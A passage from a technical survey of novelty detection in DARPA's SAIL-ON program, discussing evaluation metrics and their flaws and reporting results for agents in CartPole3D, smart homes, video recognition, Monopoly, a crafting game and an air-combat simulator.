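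Wavering can also lengthen the measured delay. Pinto and colleagues stop counting at the first alarm, but DARPA SAIL-ON's formula counts every changed episode that the agent labels as normal, even after the first alarm. By that formula, agent B's delay on change 8 would be about 93 levels instead of 53.

FN-CDT excludes missed trials, so an agent can improve its score by detecting only obvious changes. The score can also worsen when the agent detects more changes. If the agent in the ten-trial example learned to catch its two missed changes after 30 episodes each, its CDT would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, but its FN-CDT would double from 6 to 12.

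An agent can get a middling CDT without any ability to detect novelty. Suppose an agent ignores its observations and raises an alarm with a 1% chance each day. In a smart-home trial with 40 normal days followed by 160 changed ones, its chance of a correct detection is 0.99^40 × (1 − 0.99^160), or about 0.53. Its failure is clear only from its other metrics, an FP of 0.33 and an average delay of about 59 days. If designers knew that changes always came between days 30 and 50, they could build an agent that raised its only alarm on day 51 and got a CDT of 1, an FP of 0 and a delay of only about 11 days. Evaluators therefore have to hide both the day the change starts and the range of days on which it could start, or include trials in which nothing changes.

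FP is the same whether a trial has one false alarm or twenty. False alarms also accumulate over a trial, so FP values from trials of different lengths are not comparable.

ONRP and INRP depend heavily on what the change does to the task. Pinto and colleagues call a change a bonus if the best agents can then outperform the baseline's earlier performance, a hazard if they can't reach it, and neutral if they can roughly match it. An agent may score above 1 after a bonus without adapting, and even an ideal agent scores below 1 after a hazard. In one hazard case, agent B scored only 0.12 on their version of the reaction metric, where 0.5 means matching the baseline's earlier performance. But agent B's share of its and the baseline's combined performance in the last ten levels was 0.74, so it was performing far better than the baseline under the same change.

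OPTI, IPTI and APTI avoid this problem by comparing both agents on the same changed episodes, but their scores depend on how badly the baseline does. If the baseline wins no games after the change, an agent that wins 1% of its games gets a perfect 1.0.

None of the five reaction metrics includes the agent's own performance before the change. An agent that won 60% of its games all along would have the same ONRP and OPTI as one that fell to 20% and then recovered enough to average 60%. Holder and colleagues found that some agents were resilient because their methods did not depend on what had changed, and they note that reaction performance does not directly depend on accurate detection. A high OPTI is therefore weak evidence that an agent detected the change.

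In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) separate resilience from learning more clearly. They trained an agent in a small grid world to open a door with one key, then changed which key worked. Their resilience metric, which compares the trained agent before it adapts with an agent that acts at random, was only 0.05, so the old behaviour had become almost useless. The agent took roughly 300,000 more steps to reach a reward of about 0.8. A single average over the episodes after the change would have merged the initial collapse with the slow recovery.

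### Measuring difficulty

Whether a CDT of 0.6 is a good result depends on how subtle the changes were. One of DARPA's original aims was a theory of novelty with quantitative measures of difficulty, but the program ended without a clear way to measure difficulty in advance (see the section on defining novelty).

The evaluators labelled the changes easy, medium or hard. In the smart homes, for example, one, two or three visitors came to stay, or the day's activities ran at 2, 5 or 10 times normal speed. The labels had no settled meaning. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) applies them to both detection and adaptation, but a longer version of the same work, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), applies them only to adaptation.

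This matters because, as Holder, Eaves and colleagues observe, changes that are harder to adapt to tend to be easier to detect, since they cause a larger drop in performance. An agent might therefore have a higher CDT on "hard" changes than on "easy" ones, and its average over all three levels depends on how many changes at each level the evaluators included.

Both papers on complexity distinguish the complexity of a domain, meaning its space of possibilities, from the difficulty of a particular novelty within it. They divide complexity into an intrinsic part and a part that depends on the agent's skills and goals. One example is an underwater vehicle whose planning software was developed in a simulator, where any change in sensor readings meant that something important had changed. In the sea, the readings vary constantly for unimportant reasons, so an unmodified vehicle could report one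 discrepancy after another and get stuck replanning. These false alarms result from the sea's greater complexity, and testing in the simulator would not have revealed them.

Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues propose estimating complexity from a domain's dimensionality, sparsity and diversity. These estimates may help compare domains, but they don't measure the difficulty of a particular change. How much the baseline agent's performance drops is a more direct measure, but it is available only after the trial and reflects the difficulty for that agent alone. Without an independent measure, it's hard to tell whether a higher score in a later evaluation reflects a better agent or easier changes. SAIL-ON's three major evaluations are especially hard to compare because each added new types of novelty and new domains.

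### What blind trials leave out

Holder and colleagues acknowledge that peer reviewers struggle to verify results when the novelties and the methods for generating them are hidden, but they consider the separation essential. Evaluators can publish the changes after the test for reviewers to inspect, as they did for the smart homes. Designers can then prepare for those changes, so the next blind test needs new ones.

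The trials are also simpler than real use. Each contains one sudden change that never goes away, and Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know there will be only one. An agent can therefore stop looking for changes after its first alarm. The trials do not test whether it would notice a second change, a gradual change or a return to normal.

They are also a short test of false alarms. An agent with an FP of 0.05 over 40 normal days has about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the days are independent. The smart-home agents also had help that a real home could not easily provide. After each prediction, the test system gave them their accuracy so far, based on labels that people had added to the recordings. A sudden drop in accuracy is itself evidence of a change.

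The designers didn't know the particular changes, but they knew the general types because DARPA had the agent teams help revise the hierarchy. The evaluators could only use changes they had thought of and could produce. Holder and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks are those nobody has yet considered, even in simulation. The smart-home recordings covered 11 activities, and the evaluators had no real data on any others, so they never tested whether an agent would notice a resident doing something entirely new.

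## Statistical detectors in SAIL-ON agents

Some agents in SAIL-ON's blind trials used statistical methods like those in earlier sections. One agent balances a pole and uses Weibull curves to recognize unusual measurements. Another labels activities in smart homes and calculates how probable each observation is. Researchers funded by the program also studied unknown classes in videos and photographs, but they used public datasets instead of blind trials.

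### A Weibull agent for CartPole3D

CartPole3D is a three-dimensional version of the pole-balancing game. The cart can move in four directions across a floor, and independently moving balls can hit it and knock the pole over. An episode lasts up to 200 time steps, and the score is the share of those steps for which the pole stays up.

*Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that chooses its pushes by simulating them one or two steps ahead. The simulation is slightly wrong even in the normal world, because the game gives the agent truncated positions and velocities. The agent therefore has to distinguish a real change from its usual prediction errors. Its detector works in five steps.

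1. Compute 64 measures. Of these, 34 are static and describe where the objects start, 9 are dynamic and describe how fast things move, and 21 are prediction errors. Because the number of balls varies, the measures use minimums and maximums over all the balls.
2. Record these measures in 3,000 normal runs, and fit a Weibull curve to the 100 most extreme values of each.
3. At every time step of a new episode, use the curves to turn each measure into a probability that it is an outlier, and add up the 64 probabilities.
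4. Compare the distribution of these sums over the episode with their distribution in normal episodes.
5. Accumulate the evidence from one episode to the next, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold.

The comparison in step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the sums have mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t in the new episode, and μ_n and σ_n in normal ones, and both distributions are roughly Gaussian, then

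KL = log(σ_n/σ_t) + (σ_t² + (μ_t − μ_n)²)/(2σ_n²) − 1/2.

Suppose the sums normally have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the mean rises to 0.12, the divergence is 0.02, but if it rises to 0.3, the divergence is 2. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation doubles, the divergence is 0.81, so the detector can also react to changes that don't affect the mean.

An alarm based on single time steps would not have worked. The dynamic measures and prediction errors alone produce 6,000 values in a full episode. Even if every measure were perfectly Gaussian, about 16 of those values would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance.

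The designers also had too few collisions to model, about 50, because they used only the first 40 steps of each training run to keep collisions rare. Episodes that end early give the detector little to compare as well. The designers therefore added an ad hoc rule that raises the probability of novelty after several failures in a row, so novelty detection depends partly on the agent's own performance.

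The agent identifies the type of change by checking which measures were unusual. Unusual starting positions suggest a change in the balls themselves, and unusual velocities suggest a change in how they move.

### What the blind test found

Boult's group at the University of Colorado built the agent, and a separate group at Washington State University designed the changes. The evaluators used four of SAIL-ON's novelty types at three levels of difficulty, with 30 trials for each combination. "Agents" here means the balls, which might differ in number or size, and "actions" means their behaviour, such as aiming at the cart.

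| Type | Difficulty | Trials detected | Average delay (episodes) | Trials with "normal" performance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Easy | 100% | 3.8 | 98% | 0.83 |
| Agents | Medium | 100% | 3.7 | 92% | 0.75 |
| Agents | Hard | 100% | 3.8 | 88% | 0.64 |
| Actions | Easy | 100% | 15.3 | 80% | 0.63 |
| Actions | Medium | 100% | 6.4 | 42% | 0.44 |
| Actions | Hard | 100% | 4.0 | 17% | 0.32 |
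| Relations | All | 3% | – | 99% | 0.87 |
| Interactions | All | 1% | – | 98% | 0.90 |

The agent raised no false alarms before the change in any of the 360 trials. This is strong evidence of a low false-alarm rate, at least over the 20 to 40 normal episodes in each trial.

Boult and colleagues claim that the agent detected nearly 100% of the changes that were not nuisances. They count performance as normal if it stays within two standard deviations of its usual average. By that test, performance suffered in 7% of the trials with changed balls, 54% of those with changed behaviour, and 1% to 2% of the rest. The agent detected every change in the balls or their behaviour, so it caught about 95% of all harmful cases. The few it missed may have been due to chance, since performance occasionally falls outside that range even when nothing has changed.

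The claim therefore holds, but more than four-fifths of the harmful cases came from a single type of change, in the balls' behaviour. The agent was well equipped to detect this type because it measured the balls' speeds directly.

The agent detected novelty in about 43% of the trials with normal performance, nearly all of which involved changes to the balls or their behaviour. Probably not all of these were really nuisances. With the hardest changes to the balls, the agent's average score was 0.64, compared with about 0.9 in the interaction trials. Yet 88% of the trials with those hardest changes passed as normal, so the test evidently misses fairly large losses.

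The few detections of relation and interaction changes may have been false alarms, because they seem to have come long after the changes. The paper reports an average delay of 5.1 episodes for medium interaction changes, but the agent detected only one of those 30 changes, and the delay in a single trial has to be a whole number. The average could be 5.1 if it covers all 30 trials and counts each miss as zero. In that case, the one detection came 153 episodes after the change, and the three detections of hard relation changes took about 74 episodes on average.

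Part of the problem was that the designers had guessed wrong about what these types would involve. They expected "interactions" to mean balls hitting the cart, and included measures of collisions and failures. They now suspect that the evaluators changed how the balls behaved towards each other. The agent could hardly notice balls that coordinated, because it merged the data for all the balls into one set of minimums and maximums. For "relations", the designers expected changes such as a tilted floor, which should have shown up in the prediction errors. They suggest that the effects were too small to distinguish from the noise of collisions and imperfect simulation.

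How well the agent played depended little on whether it detected the change. Its OPTI, where 0.5 means no better than the baseline agent, was 0.55 both for relation changes, which it almost never detected, and for changes to the balls, which it always detected. It also always detected changes in the balls' behaviour, but its OPTI for these was 0.49, slightly worse than the baseline. The agent's advantage came mostly from simulating its moves, and neither agent could avoid fast balls aimed at the cart.

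### Was the Weibull curve necessary?

Boult and colleagues also tested a version of the agent that used Gaussian curves instead of Weibull curves. At first it raised false alarms in every trial. They then made it ignore any value within three standard deviations of the mean, which lowered the false-alarm rate to 28% of trials for changes to the balls and 23% for changes to their behaviour. It correctly detected the changes in the other 72% and 77% of trials.

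Each pair of figures adds up to 100%, so the Gaussian version never missed these changes and failed only through false alarms. The paper lists its delays as 2.7 episodes for changes to the balls and 4.9 for changes to their behaviour, shorter than the Weibull version's 3.8 and 8.6. If the averages again count failed trials as zero, the Gaussian version's true delays were about 3.7 and 6.4, so it was clearly faster only for changes in behaviour.

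Boult and colleagues attribute the false alarms to some measures having much thicker tails than a Gaussian curve, which makes extreme values common even in the normal world. This fits the results, but a higher alarm threshold might also have removed many of the false alarms, and the paper doesn't report a comparison across thresholds. Extreme value theory also doesn't strictly justify the Weibull curve for every measure. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that velocities have no obvious upper limit and that another curve might suit them better.

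### Surprisal in smart homes

Holder and colleagues tested OTACON in the smart-home trials described in the last section. The agent works alongside an ordinary classifier that labels the resident's activity from the latest 30 sensor readings.

OTACON first fits a probabilistic model to the classifier's training data, arranged as a table with one row per observation and one column per feature, such as the hour or the number of readings from a sensor. The model groups columns that vary together, then sorts the rows into categories within each group. The model is Bayesian nonparametric, so it infers the number of groups and categories from the data and always gives a new observation some chance of belonging to a new category.

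For each new observation x, OTACON computes the surprisal, −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of x under the model. Suppose 10% of a home's readings come from the kitchen and 4% from the hour after 3 a.m. If location and time were independent, 0.4% of readings would come from the kitchen during that hour, and each would have a surprisal of 5.5. If the resident almost never cooks at night and the true share is 1 in 100,000, the surprisal is 11.5. A detector that examined each feature separately would not flag either the kitchen or the hour as unusual.

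OTACON passes the surprisals to a change-point detector to distinguish a lasting change from a single unusual event, such as a midnight snack. The detector keeps a probability for each possible number of episodes since the last change and updates these probabilities as new surprisals arrive. OTACON raises an alarm when a change has become probable enough, and it uses the most probable number of episodes to estimate when the change began.

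If the classifier's performance has dropped, OTACON retrains it at regular intervals on examples from after the change. Retraining on new examples alone worked poorly at first because there were too few of them, so the designers kept older examples in the training set until newer ones replaced them. They chose the retraining interval using mock novelties they had created.

OTACON also monitors the classifier's label probabilities and its accuracy. Holder and colleagues attribute much of its success to this.

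The evaluators ran 90 trials for each of SAIL-ON's eight novelty types. The table gives correctly detected trials (CDT), trials with false alarms (FP) and initial performance (INRP), where 1 equals the baseline's accuracy before the change.

| Type | Change in the home | Initial performance | CDT | FP | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | More sensors | 1.03 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 103.0 |
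| 2. Agents | Routine from a later date | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 13.5 |
| 3. Actions | Data from another resident | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 6.5 |
| 4. Relations | Sensors off in one room | 1.04 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 95.2 |
| 5. Interactions | Visitors | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 6. Environment | Cold sets off motion sensors | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 36.5 |
| 7. Goals | Pretended departures | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 18.7 |
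| 8. Events | Day speeded up | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 48.2 |

OTACON raised false alarms in only 24 of the 720 trials. Its detection rate closely followed the loss of performance. It detected each of the four changes that lowered initial performance to 0.91 or less in at least 87% of trials, and each of the others in at most 57%.

OTACON detected the addition of sensors in only 17% of trials. To create this change, the evaluators silenced some sensors during the normal days and then switched them back on. The low rate is surprising because readings from a sensor that had always been silent should be extremely improbable, unless the model's training data already included that sensor. The result suggests that OTACON's alarm depended heavily on the classifier's accuracy and much less on the sensor readings.

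Holder and colleagues consider the changes that hardly affected performance to be nuisances, so OTACON had little need to detect or adapt to them. By that standard, a CDT of 0.17 isn't really a failure. But detecting the added sensors and retraining the classifier could have made it more accurate.

### Simpler detectors and constant retraining

Holder and colleagues compared OTACON with two established methods. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the classifier's error rate and signals a change when that rate rises several standard deviations above its earlier level. The incremental Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares recent values of each feature with earlier ones by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

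With its default settings, DDM raised a false alarm in every trial because the classifier's accuracy normally varied a great deal from day to day. The KS test also reacted far too early. The researchers therefore doubled DDM's limit from three standard deviations to six, and required at least 60% of the features to have triggered the KS test before it raised an alarm. The table shows the results after this tuning and the homes that supplied the data.

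| Type | Homes | DDM: CDT | DDM: FP | KS: CDT | KS: FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SH3 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 2 | SH4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | SH1, SH2 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 4 | SH3 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 5 | SH1, SH2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 6 | SH2 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 7 | SH3 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 8 | SH3 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

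DDM was clearly unsuitable, but the KS test is harder to judge. On type 6, it detected 90% of the changes, compared with 57% for OTACON, with slightly fewer false alarms and a shorter delay. On type 3, it did about as well as OTACON. Holder and colleagues nevertheless conclude that OTACON was superior.

The KS test's success depended mostly on the home. It raised false alarms in 9% to 14% of trials with data from SH1 and SH2, and in 63% to 88% of trials with data from SH3 and SH4. The single setting used for all four homes was therefore too sensitive for SH3 and SH4. Settings chosen from each home's normal data might have done much better, but the paper doesn't report trying them.

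However, chance may explain part of the KS test's lead on type 6. Once a feature had triggered the test, it stayed in the count, so the method might eventually have raised an alarm even if nothing had changed. It raised an alarm in almost every trial, either before or after the change. Its average delay on type 6 was 30 days, long enough for chance triggers to have contributed. Trials without any change would have shown how often the method raises false alarms.

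To test adaptation, the researchers also built IDEAL, a classifier that retrains at the end of each day on the latest 100,000 examples and needs no novelty detector. It receives correct labels for half of its predictions from the start, whereas OTACON receives them only after raising an alarm. OTACON adapted about as well as IDEAL to most changes, and better to the change of resident. Holder and colleagues suggest that IDEAL fitted too closely to one resident or the other.

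OTACON fell somewhat short of IDEAL on types 4, 6 and 8, three of the four types it detected least often. Missing a supposed nuisance therefore seems to have hurt OTACON's performance, because it didn't collect the labels that could have improved its classifier. IDEAL's results suggest that a home with plenty of labels and computing power may not need a detector to adapt. A detector is more useful when labels are expensive, since it signals when to request them.

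### Unknown activities in videos

The smart-home trials never included a new activity, but *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that adds new activities in video. The test uses Kinetics, a series of video datasets that grew from 400 to 700 classes of human activity. It begins with about 400 classes and adds the rest in ten stages, for a total of 718. At each stage, a system has to classify a mixture of known and new activities before receiving any labels for them.

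The systems then received labels for none, half or all of the new training videos. Those that received half had to select which videos should be labelled first, as a company with a limited budget for human labelling might.

Most of the systems combined a network trained on the original 400 classes with a small classifier that could learn new ones. They flagged an activity as unknown when the video's highest softmax probability fell below a threshold set to reject about 10% of familiar validation videos. Another system modelled each class as a mixture of Gaussians and tried to sort the unknown videos into new classes by itself. Prijatelj and colleagues also tried the Extreme Value Machine, but dropped it because it was less accurate than the small classifier at the first stage and needed too much memory and time.

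None of the systems detected unknown activities well, and the softmax threshold was the best of them. With full feedback, the Gaussian system labeled nearly every video as known. This gave it high accuracy, because 84% of the training videos at the first new stage and 95% at the sixth were known. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for a detector that always gives the same answer, showed that it had detected almost no unknown activities.

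The rarity of new activities would also have limited a better detector. The sixth stage added 34,287 training videos of known activities and 1,870 of new ones. A detector that wrongly rejected 10% of the known videos would raise about 3,400 false alarms. Even if it caught every new activity, only about 35% of its alarms would be correct.

Sorting the unknown videos into new classes was even harder. Most systems scored below 0.1 and none exceeded 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the groups match the true classes.

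Accuracy on the overall task fell from stage to stage even for systems that received every label, and the small classifier did only slightly worse without any labels. Prijatelj and colleagues attribute the decline to the original networks, which they left unchanged after training on the first 400 classes. Those networks may have discarded details needed only for the later activities. But the number of classes also grew, which by itself makes classification harder, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the networks.

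They also altered familiar videos in ways the networks had not been trained to handle. Inverting the colours or rotating the picture clearly lowered performance, while blurring hardly affected the better network.

### Detecting that a whole batch has changed

Sometimes an operator only needs to know that unknown inputs have become more common and that the classifier needs attention, not which inputs are unknown. Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues studied this problem in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, using an ImageNet classifier that was 79.3% accurate on known classes.

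Each test had 4,000 photographs, divided into batches of 100. In the first half, 1% of the photographs showed unknown classes. In the second half, the share rose to a fixed level between 2% and 25%, and the detectors had to find the first batch after the rise. The researchers ran 10,000 tests at each of the 24 levels.

The simplest detector raised an alarm when a batch's average top softmax probability fell. Two others applied the same KL formula as the CartPole3D agent, one to softmax probabilities and one to scores from the Extreme Value Machine. Another checked whether the Extreme Value Machine rated more images than expected as likely to be unknown.

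All the methods that used more of the distribution did much better than the average alone, and with batches of 100 they did about equally well. With batches of 20 or 25, the methods based on the Extreme Value Machine clearly outperformed softmax. A weaker score can be good enough if the operator can wait for more images. When Jafarzadeh and colleagues set the threshold to give no false alarms, even the best method missed the change in 5.68% of tests. They attribute the misses to unknown images whose features overlap with those of known ones.

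A large change in the share of unknown images is much easier to detect than a small one. Suppose a detector flags roughly 40% of unknown images and 5% of known ones. If 1% of images are unknown, it flags an average of about 5.4 images per batch of 100, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 from chance. If the share of unknown images rises to 25%, the average rises to about 13.8, enough to notice in a single batch. If the share rises only to 2%, the average rises to about 5.7, and an agent would have to average about 165 batches before that difference reached two standard deviations of the average.

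A lasting change produces new evidence in every episode, so a weak signal can build up. This helps explain why the CartPole3D agent and OTACON did so well on some changes, while the video systems, which had to judge each video separately, struggled. The signal also has to be large compared with normal variation, which it wasn't for the drift detectors in the noisier homes.

More episodes don't help if the change doesn't affect what the detector measures. If the balls in CartPole3D coordinate but stay within their usual range of positions and speeds, the agent's minimums and maximums stay normal. Boult and colleagues propose tracking the balls separately and looking for patterns among them. That could reveal coordination, but only because the designers now know to look for it.

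## Detecting novelty when an agent's predictions fail

Other SAIL-ON agents explicitly predict what their actions will do and treat a mismatch between prediction and result as evidence that the world has changed. If an agent in the pogo-stick world chops a tree and gets no log, some of its knowledge about trees is wrong. Where an action always has the same result, one mismatch can be enough to detect a change. Dice games and noisy simulators constantly produce mismatches even when nothing has changed, so the designers again need statistics and a threshold. The two approaches overlap, since the CartPole3D agent also used prediction errors.

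### Keeping track of the rules in Monopoly

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plays Monopoly, in which players buy properties and charge each other rent until only one is solvent. The agent looks one move ahead and values each position by adding up its unmortgaged properties, the rent it expects to gain or lose in the short and long term, and the income from the best colour set it could complete. It then makes the most valuable move that doesn't risk bankruptcy.

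This calculation uses quantities such as rents, the size of each colour set and the odds of each dice roll. The agent stores an expected value for each. It reads some current values directly from the game and infers others from results, for instance by selling a property and checking how much it receives. If a value has changed, the agent uses the new one in its calculation without retraining.

Dice require more evidence. A seven proves immediately that a die has an extra side, but a loaded die differs from a fair one only in how often each face comes up. The agent models these frequencies with a Dirichlet distribution, which in effect adds imaginary earlier rolls to the real ones. Suppose it starts with ten imaginary rolls of each face and then counts 30 sixes in 60 real rolls. Its estimated probability of a six rises from 10/60 (17%) to 40/120 (33%).

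Independent evaluators tested the agent in trials of 100 games against three simple baseline players, and changed the game partway through each trial. They used three kinds of change. Class changes added new kinds of property or action, attribute changes altered values such as rents and mortgage rates, and representation changes moved properties around the board or between colour sets. A change counted as detected only if the agent had raised no false alarm before it.

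| Change | Difficulty | Detected | Detected, best competitor | Games won | Games won, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class | Easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class | Medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class | Hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute | Easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute | Medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute | Hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
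| Representation | Easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation | Medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation | Hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent was best at detecting attribute changes, which fits its design, since it stores attribute values. Its low detection rates for other kinds of novelty are harder to interpret because they combine misses with early false alarms.

The agent's success at detecting changes often did not match its success at winning. It detected hard representation changes in only 32% of trials but won 82% of its games, more than on the unchanged board. It evaluates the board as it currently stands, so it can probably play well on a rearranged board without detecting the change. With hard class changes, it detected twice as many as the best competitor but won far fewer games, 29% against 43%. Detection may have helped little here because the agent's calculation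 has no place for a new kind of property or action, but this is a guess, because the evaluators kept the details of the changes secret.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues credit the agent's win rates partly to its ability to adjust to novelty, but it was already the stronger player. It led the best competitor by 13 points both before any change and after easy class changes, so it adapted to those changes no better than its rival did.

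The comparison has other weaknesses. The "best competitor" may be a different team across columns or rows. The percentages also look like fractions of about 25 to 31 trials (90.32%, the unrounded figure for easy attribute changes, is 28 out of 31), which would give each detection rate a standard error of up to 10 points.

### Checking each step of a plan

Goel and colleagues' agent stores the preconditions and effects of each action it can take in the pogo-stick world, so it can check this knowledge at four points.

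1. When it plans. If it finds no plan for a goal that should be achievable, something in the world must differ from what it knows. The crafting table may be missing, for example.
2. Before an action. Earlier steps should have established the action's preconditions. If a tree has vanished, a new character may have taken it.
3. When it acts. The agent compares the reported success or failure of the action with what it expected.
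4. After an action. It compares the new state of the world with the predicted one, even if the action succeeded. An unexpected extra item counts as novel.

The evaluators ran 864 trials, three for each of 288 changes. Each trial had 50 episodes, and the first 5 to 20 were normal. An agent that used only these checks correctly detected the change in 83.3% of trials and raised false alarms in 3.2%. It detected changes quickly, labelling an average of 0.69 changed episodes as normal.

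However, the developers knew 216 of the 288 changes while building the agent, and the main results combine these with the 72 hidden ones. The 83.3% figure is therefore weaker evidence of how well the agent handles unforeseen changes than a result from a fully blind test would be.

The table breaks down the results by SAIL-ON's novelty types, plus two older categories, attributes and representations. The middle column shows results when the agent also has a model of other characters, which the next part explains. The last column gives the basic agent's score after the change as a percentage of an ordinary planning agent's score before the change.

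| Change | Detected, checks only | Detected, with actor model | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.9% | 88.9% | 95.8% |
| Attributes | 86.7% | 85.4% | 63.2% |
| Representations | 85.0% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Actors | 92.3% | 96.3% | 63.3% |
| Actions | 61.1% | 74.1% | 103.0% |
| Relations | 96.3% | 90.7% | 70.7% |
| Interactions | 64.2% | 68.5% | 71.7% |
| Environment | 92.2% | 95.5% | 44.2% |
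| Goals | 70.0% | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Events | 77.3% | 77.3% | 51.0% |

The basic agent was worst at detecting changes to actions, interactions and goals. Changes to actions and goals hardly affected its score, so many of those it missed may have been nuisances. Its weakness on interactions is more serious, because it missed or falsely anticipated over a third of these changes and scored well below normal. In one such change, traders are sometimes too busy to deal with the agent.

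A detected mismatch doesn't always lead to the right explanation. In one test, the agent could no longer collect rubber from a tap on a tree, and had to break the tap to get it. The agent noticed the failure immediately, but its search for alternatives left out actions that involve two objects, so it usually gave up. It succeeded only rarely, when a rival chopped down the tree first. The agent then broke the tap to move it to another tree, and unexpectedly received rubber.

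### Predicting other characters and images

The rules for the agent's own actions don't predict what other characters will do, such as the pogoist, a rival who also wants to craft a pogo stick. So Goel and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 normal runs to estimate how likely each type of character is to take each action. The agent reports a novelty when a character does something very unlikely. It can also compare a character's behaviour with every known type, and so recognize a pogoist who has started acting like a trader.

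This actor model helped most with changed goals, where it raised detection from 70.0% to 95.6%. In one example, the pogoist began to mine diamonds first, which could leave none for the agent. The basic agent never detected the change but did well anyway because its plan happened to start with diamonds. With the actor model, the agent detected the change and deliberately mined diamonds early.

The actor model also raised more false alarms. Small accidents, such as where a broken block lands, can make normal behaviour look improbable. In three trials without any change, it flagged only 3 of 150 episodes, but these were spread over two of the trials. The agent also got worse at correctly detecting new objects because it raised early alarms in 8.7% of those trials, up from 1.6%.

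Goel and colleagues tried a similar approach with images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on normal views of the game. It usually reconstructs familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a novelty score. The system divides each view into small patches and scores an episode by the patch with the highest error, since a new object may occupy only a few pixels in the background.

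The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of alarms on a set of known changes were real. On changes they had not seen, the figure fell to 85.1%. They attribute the drop to differences between the test sets, and most of it may be because novelty was less common in the second set. The published rates imply about 5.6 novel episodes for each normal one in the first set, but only about two in the second. If the second set had the same proportions as the first, about 94% of its alarms would have been real. However, the share of normal episodes that caused false alarms also rose, from 19% to 30%.

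The next table compares whole agents. The "learner" is a component that uses trial and error to find a new way of doing something when an action stops working.

| Agent | Trials detected | Trials with false alarms | Tasks completed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only | 83.3% | 3.2% | 64.4% |
| Checks and actor model | 86.1% | 6.1% | 64.0% |
| Checks and learner | 84.7% | 2.3% | 66.6% |
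| Checks, actor model and learner | 88.7% | 1.6% | 61.9% |
| Images only | 56.6% | 34.1% | – |

The agent with the most components detected novelty best but performed worst at its task. Goel and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the learner's experiments change the world and other characters respond in unusual ways. The actor model would then flag these responses as novelty, leading the agent to explore even more and neglect the pogo stick task.

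Each version went through the trials only once, so small differences may be due to chance. For example, the false-alarm rate fell from 6.1% to 1.6% when the learner was added to the actor model, although the learner isn't a detector. The drop in completed tasks looks more reliable, because the full agent completed fewer tasks in nine of the ten categories than the version with only the checks and learner.

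An agent can also learn a model of the whole environment instead of starting with rules its designers wrote. *NovelGym* describes *WorldCloner*, which learns a symbolic model of the normal world and uses it to detect novelty. Its task is simpler than making a pogo stick because it doesn't involve a long sequence of crafting steps.

### Repairing the model in a military simulator

HYDRA is a planning system that earlier work had applied to Angry Birds, Minecraft and CartPole3D. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2024), in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, adapted it to simulated air attacks. Its designers write a model of the normal world by hand, and HYDRA uses the model to make a plan and predict the result. Afterwards, it computes an inconsistency score

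C = Σ_a Σ_i γ^i · ‖o_{a,i} − e_{a,i}‖,

where o_{a,i} is the observed state of aircraft a at step i and e_{a,i} is the expected state. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight because prediction errors build up over time.

If C exceeds a threshold, HYDRA searches for a change to its model that would explain the result. For example, if a missile shoots down an aircraft that should have been out of range, HYDRA can raise the assumed range by one cell of its map, predict the battle again and check whether C falls. It keeps the change that lowers C the most and repeats the search until C drops below the threshold. The next plan avoids the larger danger zone.

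Comparing predictions with observations step by step worked less well when several aircraft moved in continuous time, because the observed steps no longer lined up with the predicted ones. Chao and colleagues therefore compared only the final states and gave extra weight to the loss of an aircraft.

The tests used changes like those Chadwick and colleagues had proposed, in campaigns of 20 battles. In the simpler of two simulators, HYDRA detected all six kinds of change without false alarms. In the more realistic simulator, which had more randomness, it did so for four.

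| Change | Detected | False alarms | Target destroyed, before | Target destroyed, after | Aircraft survived, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site near the target | 100% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Longer missile range | 100% | 22% | 78% | 9% | 64% |
| Sturdier target | 100% | 17% | 83% | 64% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 94% | 0% | 100% | 71% | 100% |

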